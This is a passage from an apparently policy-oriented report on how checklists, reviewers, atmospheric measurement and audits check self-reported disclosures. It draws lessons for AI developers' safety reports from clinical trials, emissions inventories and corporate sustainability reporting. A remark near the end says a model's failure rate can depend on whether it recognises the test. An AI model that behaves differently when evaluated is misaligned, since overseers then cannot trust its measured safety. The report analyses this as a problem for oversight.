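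Hopewell and colleagues also found that editors and authors often misapplied the checklist. They had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because the study was not a randomised trial, even though an editor had sent its authors to a website for randomised trials. Among the rest, more than a fifth of authors chose the wrong version of the checklist.

### Who checks the form, and when

The specialist's requests were clear. In one sample letter, the specialist told authors to state who in the study did not know which treatment each participant received, rather than just call the trial "double-blind". The authors had to respond while the journal was still deciding whether to publish. Peer reviewers could have made the same requests after their reminder, but they also had to judge whether the research was sound and important. The specialist only had to check the reporting, which took an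 average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

This evidence comes from 24 manuscripts at one journal, with one person doing the checking. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts before their authors could revise them, so Blanco and colleagues assigned those six a score by formula. The true benefit could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 2.6 extra items out of eight.

The case for filling in a template early is weaker. The students' prompts worked very well for some parts, such as the description of the trial's design, where the average score rose from 2.7 to 8.1. Students with the prompts also outscored the published articles on the same trials, which appeared in leading journals. But they were in a supervised session with no other work to do. When Struthers and colleagues tried a similar idea with authors working in their own time, most never sent back a paper.

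The experiment with students is also the only one of these trials that partly measured accuracy. For each trial the students wrote up, Barnes and colleagues had listed in advance the facts from the real plan that a good report would contain. If the plan said that the researchers had randomised patients in "blocks of 4", a student who wrote "blocks of 6" would not have earned credit for that fact. However, the students had the plan in front of them and no reason to misstate it, so the result shows that prompts help honest writers include true facts, but not how prompts affect writers with something to hide.

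### Forms that don't match the paper

Some journals publish authors' completed checklists beside their papers, so outsiders can check whether the checklists are accurate. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) did this for 12 randomly chosen trials in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. Six trials had used the wrong version of the checklist. The researchers compared the other six checklists with the papers on six important items, and only one checklist matched its paper on all six.

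In one case, the authors indicated on the form that their paper explained how they kept upcoming treatment assignments secret. But they wrote only that someone had made a card for each possible sequence and that "a card was picked blindly for each participant". A reader can't tell from this whether anyone could have known or changed the order. The authors may have believed that they had answered the question. Some of the other mismatches were minor, such as information appearing in a different part of the paper from the one listed.

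Twelve trials are too few for a reliable error rate. But the study raises the possibility that an unchecked form does harm, because editors who see a completed form may assume that the paper is complete too. Readers of the OECD's tick-box answers could make the same mistake.

Checkers make mistakes as well. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) tested how well junior researchers, using an online tool that guided them through CONSORT, could find reporting problems in 119 manuscripts. Two experienced reviewers set the correct answers for nine areas of reporting. The junior researchers judged an average of 6.4 areas correctly, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual peer review. They still misjudged more than a quarter of the areas, and because the study changed both the tool and the reviewers, it can't separate the effects of the two.

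One of the nine areas was whether authors had switched the trial's primary outcome, and in 36 of the 119 manuscripts they had. Finding a switch requires comparing the manuscript with a second document. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a procedure built entirely on such comparisons. A checker answers the same questions about the registered plan and the submitted manuscript, covering 18 points, and reports every mismatch to the editor. This can reveal that a statement is wrong even when it is complete and confident, which a check for missing information can't do.

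### Admitting that a precaution was not taken

The best result from a journal's own rule comes from *Nature* and its sister journals, which from May 2013 required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and also looked at papers on similar subjects in other journals.

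The main measure was whether papers reported four things: whether the scientists assigned animals to treatments at random, whether they were blinded (unaware of which animals had received which treatment), how they chose the number of animals, and whether they excluded any from the analysis. The share of *Nature* papers that reported all the relevant items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189. In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

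Most of the improvement came from papers that said the scientists had *not* taken a precaution, which also earned credit. Before the change, eight *Nature* papers reported blinding and three others said there had been none. Afterwards, 42 reported blinding and 73 said there had been none. These admissions make the reporting more complete, and they are valuable because a reader who knows that an experiment was not blinded can trust it less. But the researchers read only the papers, so they couldn't tell whether the experiments reported as blinded in those 42 had really been blinded.

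The study was not a randomised trial, so something else at *Nature* may have caused the change. For instance, its editors probably paid more attention to reporting after the announcement. That explanation would fit the specialist's success at *BMJ Open* and the failure of the unchecked form at *PLOS ONE*. But the researchers never saw the completed checklists and don't know how strictly the editors enforced them.

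### Signing for the truth

If templates don't make authors more truthful, a signature might. The OECD already asks filers for a similar confirmation.

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a promise of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In their best-known experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can raise premiums, so the customers who signed at the top appeared to be more honest. Government agencies adopted the idea.

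The original researchers and two colleagues then tried to repeat the finding in six more experiments with more than 5,700 people. They found no effect, as they reported in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020). They also released the data from the insurance experiment, and other researchers found strong evidence in 2021 that someone had fabricated it. For example, the mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

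Every customer in the insurance experiment supposedly signed the form somewhere, so this research doesn't show whether a signature is better than none. A signature can identify who is responsible for a false statement, which matters if a law punishes it. But moving the signature is not an easy way to make reports more accurate. People discovered that the result was false because they had access to the underlying data.

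### Accounts that software can check

American companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a label that software can read, such as "revenue" or "total assets". They make many mechanical mistakes in these filings, such as entering a positive number as a negative one, giving thousands as millions, attaching the wrong date or label, or inventing a label when a standard one exists.

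Automatic validation rules catch many of these errors. A program can check that assets equal liabilities plus owners' equity, that the parts of a total add up, and that no figure is negative where it shouldn't be. In *XBRL Mandate: Thousands of Filing Errors and So What?* (2013), Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng examined 4,532 filings with 4,260 errors and found that the number of errors per filing fell as companies gained experience. Better software and official guidance may also have contributed to the decline.

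Scientists could use such rules too. The abstract of Hair and colleagues' paper gives a total of 762 accepted manuscripts, but its two groups of 340 and 332 add up to 672. The abstract of the *Nature* study gives 31 out of 181 as 16.4%, which is correct only for 31 out of 189, the figure in the paper itself. A simple program would have flagged both misprints, as well as the inconsistent figures for Writer's computing time in the Transparency Index.

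These rules test whether a report is internally consistent. If Halden reports 38 failures in 2,000 trials and a failure rate of 3.8%, the program flags an error because the rate should be 1.9%. If Halden counted 38 failures but reports 20 and a rate of 1.0%, the program accepts the figures because they are consistent. Validation therefore helps correct honest mistakes, but a deliberate liar can easily pass it.

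### Language models as checkers

Assessing about 880 papers for the *Nature* study took 35 volunteers 17 months, which is far too slow for routine use. Language models are much faster. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT. The average share of items reported rose from 27% before 1990, when CONSORT did not yet exist, to 57% after 2010. Only 16% of reports described how the researchers kept treatment assignments secret.

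On 50 papers that people had already labelled, the model was right 97% of the time when it marked an item as present, but it missed 23% of the items that were there. Human reviewers later checked its decisions on 70 other papers and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

One kind of error came from the checklist as much as from the model. CONSORT asks authors to report certain events, such as a change to the trial's methods. If a paper mentioned no change, the model often counted this as a reporting failure, though there may have been no change to report. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items for this reason. Authors could remove the ambiguity by writing "no changes", much as countries use standard codes to explain empty cells in their greenhouse gas inventories.

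The choice of model can also change the result. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same 20 papers and instructions. On average, the papers met 81% of CONSORT's requirements when rated by ChatGPT-4o, 64% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' ratings almost always matched on whether a paper stated its background and aims, and differed most on whether it explained why the trial had ended. No person scored the papers, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

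Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but some of the disagreement comes from vague questions. Trained assessors in Hair and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's title named the species, but they agreed less often than chance would predict on whether the paper specified its unit of analysis.

In both studies the models were given only the published paper. They could check whether it contained a statement about randomisation, but not whether the statement was true. Srinivasan and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. A model would need the registered plan or the raw data to check the statement's accuracy.

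Language models may also write reports, with mixed results. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) cites a study in which GPT summarized trials from their full reports. Readers found GPT's summaries clearer than the originals, but the summaries left out more of the items that CONSORT requires.

### What to expect from an AI safety template

The experience at *PLOS ONE* suggests that system cards would barely change if a government or an industry body only asked developers to attach a completed template. A knowledgeable checker who can send a card back should make it more complete. At the specialist's pace of 87 minutes for eight items, checking one safety test against STREAM's 28 items would take about five hours. That is manageable for the few tests that decide a release, but a heavy workload for a card with hundreds of tests.

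Much of the improvement would probably consist of admissions, as it did at *Nature*. For example, a developer might write that it ran a test only once or had no human comparison. A template needs a "not done" option to get these answers. It should also ask for facts, such as the number of trials, because people and language models agree much better on whether a report contains a fact than on whether an explanation is adequate.

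There is much less reason to expect templates to make disclosures more accurate. Validation rules would remove careless errors, and someone checking a disclosure against the registered plan could find contradictions. But none of the trials tested whether a template stops people from deliberately giving false answers. Most authors in those trials had probably forgotten or misunderstood an item, which a reminder can fix. A reminder is unlikely to stop a developer from knowingly leaving out a damaging result.

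Developers also have no equivalent of a journal editor. *Nature* could delay a paper until its authors answered, but a developer can publish its system card whenever it likes. Unless a regulator, an auditor or a large customer can reject an incomplete card, a template for AI safety reports would be more like the form that *PLOS ONE* sent out and never checked.

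## National greenhouse gas inventories

Countries also fill in a template when they report their greenhouse gas emissions under the UN climate treaties. Unlike most AI developers, they then face outside experts who question their figures and scientists who measure the same gases in the air. The experts mostly find gaps and faulty calculations, while the scientists' measurements can show that a report is wrong even when it is complete and carefully calculated.

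A national inventory is a country's own estimate of the greenhouse gases it emits and those its forests and soils absorb. Governments can't measure every car and cow directly, so they calculate most emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. If a country has 2 million dairy cows and each emits 120 kilograms of methane a year, the herd emits 240,000 tonnes a year.

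Wealthier countries have submitted inventories since the 1990s. The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended the duty to nearly every country. The rules are in *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), published under the UNFCCC, the UN's main climate treaty. The first reports under these rules were due by the end of 2024, though the poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

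### A table with no blank cells

Governments must use methods published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN scientific body, or explain why a national variant suits them better. They must also state their emission factors and data sources. They enter the results in common tables adopted in a UNFCCC decision (2021), so a reader can compare the same row for any two countries.

If a country has no number for a row, it must enter a notation key, a short code that explains why. The last column shows how an AI developer could use the same codes in a table of safety tests.

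| Key | Meaning in an inventory | Possible use by Halden |
|---|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The country has no such activity | Halden has no image generator, so it has no image tests to report |
| NE (not estimated) | The activity may exist, but the country made no estimate | Halden did not run the test |
| NA (not applicable) | The activity exists but does not emit this gas | Halden sells a translation tool, which cannot attack a network |
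| IE (included elsewhere) | The estimate is part of another row | The result is part of a broader test's score |
| C (confidential) | The figure would reveal confidential information | Halden has the result but withholds it to protect a safeguard |

A blank could mean any of these things, but each notation key is a claim that could turn out to be false. "Not occurring" is false if a single factory is operating, and "not estimated" is false if a test log contains the missing result.

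"Not estimated" is the easiest key to abuse, so the rules limit it by size. A country may use it for a source that probably emits less than 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. (Carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) Combined emissions from all skipped sources must stay below 0.1% of the national total. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes a year, the limits are 200,000 tonnes per source and 400,000 in total. The country therefore needs a rough estimate of a source's emissions before it may skip a full estimate. Developing countries that lack capacity may use limits twice as high.

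Once a country has estimated emissions from a source, it must keep reporting them for as long as they continue. AI developers have no such duty, so AI21 could publish its electricity use for one model and omit it for the next.

Countries must also estimate the uncertainty of their figures and trends. The uncertainty of national totals is usually between 3% and 8% (Pulles, 2016, *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*). The rules recommend a second calculation for carbon dioxide from fuel. A country adds up what power stations, vehicles and other users burned, then compares the sum with an estimate based on how much fuel it produced, imported and exported. A large gap suggests that one set of records is incomplete.

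### Recalculating the past

Countries often improve their methods for estimating emissions. If a country applied a new method only to the latest year, its reported emissions would seem to jump or fall even if actual emissions had not changed. The rules therefore require the country to recalculate earlier years too, in most cases back to 1990.

Suppose a country called Marland has always assumed that each kilometre of gas pipe leaks 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. In 2026, new measurements show that the right figure is 8. Marland's 2026 report covers the years up to 2024, and emissions are in thousands of tonnes.

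| Year | Kilometres of pipe | Old factor throughout | New factor for 2024 only | New factor throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2010 | 96,000 | 960 | 960 | 768 |
| 2023 | 92,000 | 920 | 920 | 736 |
| 2024 | 90,000 | 900 | 720 | 720 |
| Fall since 1990 | 10% | 10% | 28% | 10% |

Without recalculation, Marland's leaks would seem to have fallen by 280,000 tonnes since 1990. The recalculated fall is 80,000 tonnes, so the change of method accounts for the other 200,000 tonnes, or 71% of the apparent fall.

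Recalculation can also introduce an error. If Marland has replaced old iron pipes with plastic ones, its pipes may have leaked 10 tonnes per kilometre in 1990, and the 28% fall may be real. In that case, using the new factor for every year would erase the improvement from the inventory. Marland needs evidence about the old pipes as well as the new ones.

A government might also be tempted to choose the version that makes its record look better. If its target is a percentage cut from 1990, raising the 1990 figure makes the target easier to meet. Countries must therefore publish the recalculated figures, justify them and show how they change the trend. Pulles found that wealthier countries' combined emissions for the early years, including 1990, seemed to rise from one submission to the next. At least part of the rise came from countries that joined the reporting later, so it isn't evidence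 of manipulation.

Marland can easily recalculate because it still has its records of pipe lengths. A developer that finds a fault in its grading could likewise regrade its old transcripts, if it saved them. But if it changes the test questions, it has to run the old models again. The Transparency Index had a similar problem when its researchers changed the indicators.

### What reviewers can ask, and what they can't

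Governments nominate the experts who review inventories, but the experts serve as individuals. The treaty's secretariat chooses each team to cover the main sources of emissions, and the same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

The review team starts with the submitted report and can ask for more information before and during a review week. The country should make every reasonable effort to answer within two weeks. If it marks an answer as confidential, the reviewers may read it but not publish it. Some reviews take place in the country, with its consent.

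The team sends the country a draft report within two months of the review week. The country normally has a month to object, and the team takes its objections into account in the final version. The team makes a "recommendation" where the country has not met a binding rule and an "encouragement" where the rule is only advisory. The secretariat publishes the report, so a country that rejects a criticism can't keep it secret.

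Reviewers had more power under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier agreement that set binding targets for wealthier countries. If a country did not correct a faulty figure, reviewers could replace it with a cautious estimate of their own, called an "adjustment". The Paris rules describe review as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and give reviewers no such power. They also bar reviewers from judging whether a country's climate target is ambitious enough, and from questioning a developing country's statement that it lacks the capacity to follow a particular rule in full.

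In exchange, far more countries take part. Wealthier countries used to have a full review every year. They now have one for each biennial report, and the secretariat does a simpler check of the inventories they submit in between.

### Did review improve the inventories?

Pulles compared the successive estimates that wealthier countries submitted for their 2008 emissions. If review had corrected serious errors, the estimates should have changed noticeably, perhaps in a consistent direction. Most changes to the estimates for the main sectors were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many increases as decreases, and nearly all were within the stated uncertainty.

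Forests and other land use were an exception. Some countries reported in one submission that their land had released greenhouse gases in 2008, and in another that it had absorbed them. Review teams accepted these swings year after year. Pulles suspects that the guidance is underdeveloped or that experts interpret it differently.

Pulles estimated from a survey of reviewers and secretariat staff that the reviews took about 4,000 working days a year for some 40 countries. A review took about 150 days if the team visited the country and 83 if it didn't. Only 46 of roughly 200 people answered the survey, so these figures are approximate.

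Pulles concluded that the reviews had made inventories more transparent, complete and consistent without significantly changing the totals. The evidence for those improvements is thin, since it rests mainly on the growing length of the reports. The lack of significant change in the totals doesn't show that review is useless. The study begins with submissions from 2007, when the system was already well established, so it would miss earlier corrections. It also can't show what governments would have reported if they had expected nobody to check.

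Reviewers check whether a country followed the agreed methods, not whether its reported emissions match atmospheric measurements. Climate Policy Lab (2023), a research group at Tufts University, compared the UN reports of the 20 largest emitters with figures the same countries published elsewhere. Some totals agreed and others conflicted. In some cases, the country attributed the difference to a recalculation it had not yet sent to the UN. Even when the totals agree, both may contain the same error.

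### The gas that should have disappeared

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, one tonne of it warms the climate as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide. China, which made 68% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. In October 2016, India ordered its producers to burn the gas.

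In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020), Stanley, Say and colleagues calculated that these measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes a year. They then estimated actual emissions from air samples taken at five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania.

A simplified version of their calculation starts with the concentration of HFC-23, which rose by 1.1 parts per trillion in 2018. Across the whole atmosphere, that rise amounts to about 13,600 tonnes. The atmosphere held roughly 386,000 tonnes of the gas, which has an average lifetime of about 228 years, so about 1,700 tonnes broke down during the year and new emissions must have replaced them. Total emissions for the year were therefore about 15,300 tonnes.

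Stanley and colleagues used a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and tracks how air moves between them. They estimated that emissions reached 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest level on record, with a standard error of 900 tonnes. Their 2017 estimate exceeded the reported figure by 12,500 tonnes, with a standard error of 700 tonnes. That gap is 18 times its standard error, so measurement error cannot plausibly explain it.

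The method's estimates had also matched countries' reports before 2006 and again between 2009 and 2012. During the second period, factories in developing countries could earn tradable credits for destroying HFC-23.

The samples show that the reports were wrong, but not who was responsible. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so measurements at remote stations reveal little about where it came from. Stanley and colleagues thought China had probably missed its target, but they could not rule out secret production of HCFC-22, which would have had to equal about half of the world's reported output. They also couldn't tell whether India's order had worked.

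### Following a plume to eastern China

Researchers came much closer to finding the source of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once common in insulating foam. A separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had ended permitted production of the gas by 2010, but global emissions began to rise again after 2012.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from stations much nearer the source. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling regional emissions. But at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, CFC-11 concentrations spiked when polluted air passed overhead, and the spikes grew after 2012.

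The researchers used weather data to simulate where that air had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard error of 3,000 tonnes, and the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. It accounted for about 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest could have come from anywhere without a station close enough to detect it.

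A follow-up that Rigby also worked on, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), found that emissions had fallen to 5,000 tonnes (standard error 1,000) in 2019, no higher than before 2013. Emissions fell after scientists drew attention to the rise, so exposure may have prompted a crackdown, but the measurements can't show why the factories stopped.

### Errors in both directions

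When a national inventory disagrees with atmospheric measurements, the country hasn't necessarily hidden emissions. Britain's inventory gave higher emissions of HFC-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioners, than researchers estimated from atmospheric measurements. Their method, similar to the one used for CFC-11, combined station data with simulations of the wind. The estimates depend on how well those simulations represent the weather and on the level of the gas in clean incoming air. The inventory's compilers revised their assumptions about how much refrigerant escapes and reduced their figures. A country gains nothing by exaggerating its emissions, so the overestimate was almost certainly an honest mistake.

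Alvarez and colleagues (2018), in *Science*, estimated that the American oil and gas industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, give or take 2 million, which was about 60% more than the official US inventory. They measured methane from the ground around individual sites, scaled the results up to the whole country and checked them against aircraft measurements in several regions. They attributed the difference to leaks from malfunctioning equipment, such as valves stuck open, which the inventory missed because it relied on emission factors for typical equipment.

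Scaling up from a small sample adds uncertainty because a few sites leak far more than the rest, and the sample may contain too many or too few of them. The aircraft measurements help because they cover a whole region, including sites the ground teams never visited.

### Suspicious digits

Independent measurement has also exposed problems with individual factories' reports. American plants tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with concentrations at EPA air monitors. Plants had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar falls.

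This comparison is less certain than the one for HFC-23. Wind can carry a plant's emissions away from the nearest monitor, which also picks up emissions from traffic and from small businesses that don't have to report. A plant could therefore truthfully report a 50% cut while the local concentration fell by only 10%.

De Marchi and Hamilton added a test that uses only the numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern, which is called Benford's law. It arises because a growing quantity must double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000. The expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

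If the monitor readings for a chemical roughly follow the digit pattern, the plants' reports should too. For lead and nitric acid, both closely regulated, only the monitor readings did. This suggests inaccurate reporting, though honest rounding can also distort the pattern. The test also can't identify which plants' reports were wrong.

Zahran, Iverson and colleagues later used Benford's law to study reports of lead emissions around a change in regulation. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), they concluded that the reports had become more accurate, but they call the result a "puzzle" in the paper's full title.

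Digit tests wouldn't work on most AI safety results. If Halden's refusal rates lie between 90% and 99%, they all begin with a 9. Digit tests might work on quantities that vary more widely, such as the length of each evaluation run or the computing power it used. But a developer that knows about the tests can generate false numbers that pass them.

### The American programme in 2026

Much of the detail in the US inventory comes from the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, under which about 8,200 large emitters report to EPA each year, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. In *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), EPA proposed to end the reporting requirement for most kinds of emitters. The proposal would also suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. Congress had required that industry to report, which may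 be why EPA treated it separately.

EPA has not made a final decision, but it has twice postponed the reports for 2025. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from March to October 2026. In October, EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027, partly so that companies could benefit from any rule changes in the meantime.

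EPA reversed course on methane particularly quickly. It strengthened and expanded oil and gas reporting in May 2024, according to its *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*, and proposed the suspension 16 months later. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that oil and gas companies have tried to weaken the methane rules while saving the federal system, which they rely on.

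If the programme ends, scientists can still measure greenhouse gases in the air. But they will have fewer facility reports to compare with the measurements, so it will be harder to tell which sources the inventory has underestimated.

### What could play the part of the air?

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to air samples is independent testing of released models, which records how the models behave whether or not developers report it. Suppose Halden reports that its model's failure rate on hacking requests fell from 10% to 2% in a year, while a government institute's own secret test shows a fall from 12% to 11%. The two tests needn't use the same questions, because the institute is comparing trends. Like the air monitors near American factories, the institute's test can cast serious doubt on the report without proving that Halden lied, since Halden may have trained its model on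 requests that resemble those in its own test.

The victims of AI incidents, such as Hugging Face, also keep records. If banks, hospitals and software platforms logged attacks by AI agents in a common database, outsiders could compare the total with developers' incident reports. But they could not tell from the total which developers' agents were responsible, just as Stanley and colleagues could measure global emissions but not assign them to a country. Tracing an attack to one developer would require an equivalent of the stations at Gosan and Hateruma, perhaps an identifying mark in each agent's network traffic.

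Computing power could provide another check, because it is physical and developers pay for it. An auditor could add up the computing time in Halden's test logs and compare it with the bill, much as countries compare fuel burned with fuel supplied. If the logs show 2,000 hours of chip time and the bill shows 10,000, Halden may have left out some test runs. This would help expose selective reporting, but outsiders would need access to the bill.

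None of these records provides as strong a check on AI developers as the atmosphere provides on emissions reports. HFC-23 remains in the air for centuries, and scientists can sample it in Tasmania without a factory's permission. If a developer runs a test and deletes the results, there may be no trace outside the company, and nobody else can sample a model that the developer never releases. Failure rates are also harder to compare than tonnes of gas, which are the same in any laboratory, because a model's failure rate depends on how someone tests it and can depend on whether the model recognises the test.

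Delay is another problem. Stanley and colleagues published their findings in January 2020, two years after the end of 2017, the last year for which they had countries' reports. An AI developer would probably have replaced a model in that time.

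## Corporate sustainability reports

Many large companies publish a yearly report on their environmental impact, their treatment of workers and how they are run, which investors call environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Scientists can check national greenhouse gas inventories against measurements of the air, but much of a sustainability report has no such check. Like an AI developer's safety report, it is largely the company's own account of its conduct. Companies have published such reports since 1989, long enough for researchers to see whether they kept their promises.

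### Competing standards

A typical report covers greenhouse gas emissions, water use, workplace injuries, staff turnover and the make-up of the board. Companies divide their emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from the company's own sources, such as boilers and lorries, Scope 2 from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers.

Several organisations have written standards for these reports. The Global Reporting Initiative focuses on a company's effects on people and the environment, and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board on matters likely to affect investors. Many companies also answer a yearly questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) points out that companies have broad discretion over what to report because many of the standards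 are voluntary or apply in only one jurisdiction.

### From voluntary to compulsory, and partly back

Governments began to make reporting compulsory so that investors could compare companies. The European Union did the most, with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, the directive originally covered listed companies and any company that met two of three thresholds: assets of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees.

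In February 2026 the EU restricted the duty to report on sustainability to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A manufacturer with 600 employees and €200 million in turnover met the old thresholds but falls below the new ones. The purpose was to cut the reporting burden and limit the demands that reach smaller firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). The European Commission also planned to substantially reduce the number of data points and drop the requirement to write industry-specific standards, according to CSSF's *Omnibus package*. Member states have until March 2027 to put the new directive into national law.

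American rules did not get as far. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted disclosure rules on emissions, climate risks and the financial effects of severe weather. It suspended them a month later while courts considered challenges, and stopped defending them in March 2025, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) recounts. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rules as too costly. Public comments closed on 3 August, and the remaining step was a final vote by the commissioners.

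Chemnick's *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (2026) reports that managers of public pension funds objected that companies don't always provide this information unless required to. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that, even without the SEC's rules, companies must still disclose climate matters that are material, meaning important to investors, and that the rules against fraud still apply. California has its own emissions reporting law, with a deadline in August 2026.

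### Publishing the harmless figures

A company can publish many figures and still leave out the ones that matter most. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, looked for this in 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. For each company, they compared the share of relevant environmental indicators it disclosed with the share of its total environmental damage that those disclosed indicators represented.

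An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railway company that discloses 22 of 27 pollutants, or 81%, which makes it look open. If those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, the five it omits cause almost half, and its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

The score can also be negative. Suppose a steelmaker discloses only its greenhouse gas emissions, which are one of 20 indicators but cause 80% of its damage. Its score is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, because it published little but chose the most important figure. Because the score measures only misleading selection, a company that publishes nothing scores 0, the same as one that publishes everything.

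In the draft's results, companies tended to publish their more damaging indicators, whether or not they had a foreign stock market listing. The average predicted score was −0.051 for companies without a listing and −0.106 for those with one, where negative scores indicate more damaging disclosures. Marquis and Toffel describe the first group as engaging in selective disclosure "nearly twice as much", but the results don't suggest that most companies hid their worst figures.

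More damaging companies had lower scores for selective disclosure, especially in countries with many environmental campaign groups. Marquis and Toffel conclude that scrutiny deters selective disclosure. The scores may also be lower because greenhouse gases cause much of the damage at heavy polluters, and many companies publish their emissions anyway. The draft adjusts for differences between industries, which only partly addresses this problem. The damage figures are also estimates by the research firm Trucost, based largely on each company's revenue in different industries.

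The same calculation would work for a system card if someone independent assigned the weights. If Halden published 45 of its 50 test results and left out the five on biological weapons, it would have disclosed 90% of the results but perhaps only half of what readers most need to know.

### Emissions targets that vanished

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020. It didn't mention the target in its financial statements that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

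Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, found that this was common. They used companies' answers to CDP's annual questions about current emissions targets and progress towards them. They selected 1,041 companies with targets for 2020 that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. They then looked at what each company had last reported about its target.

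| Outcome | How the researchers defined it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The company reported that it had reached the target | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | The company still reported on the target in 2021 but had not reached it | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | The company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 320 (30.7%) |

The researchers excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP's questionnaire altogether, since a merger or bankruptcy could explain why they stopped. The 320 companies they counted still answered the questionnaire but no longer mentioned the target.

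Some companies had more than one target. The researchers counted a company as failed if it missed any of them, and as achieved if it met at least one and reported no failure. A company that met one target and silently dropped another therefore counts as achieved, so the count of 320 companies with a vanished target is probably too low. But the researchers identified disappearances from the CDP data alone, and read companies' own sustainability reports only for the 88 that failed. Some of the 320 may have explained the change in those reports.

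#### What the missing results would have shown

Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies dropped their targets because they expected to miss them, and others because they had adopted stricter ones. On average, these companies had cut emissions about as much as those that achieved their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains little, because only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

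The researchers could work out the missing result for some companies with absolute targets, which are promises to cut total emissions by a stated amount. Many of these companies kept publishing their total emissions after dropping the target. Of the companies that dropped absolute targets, 63.2% would have missed them. The researchers couldn't work out results for intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of something such as output or revenue, because they lacked the figures for those units.

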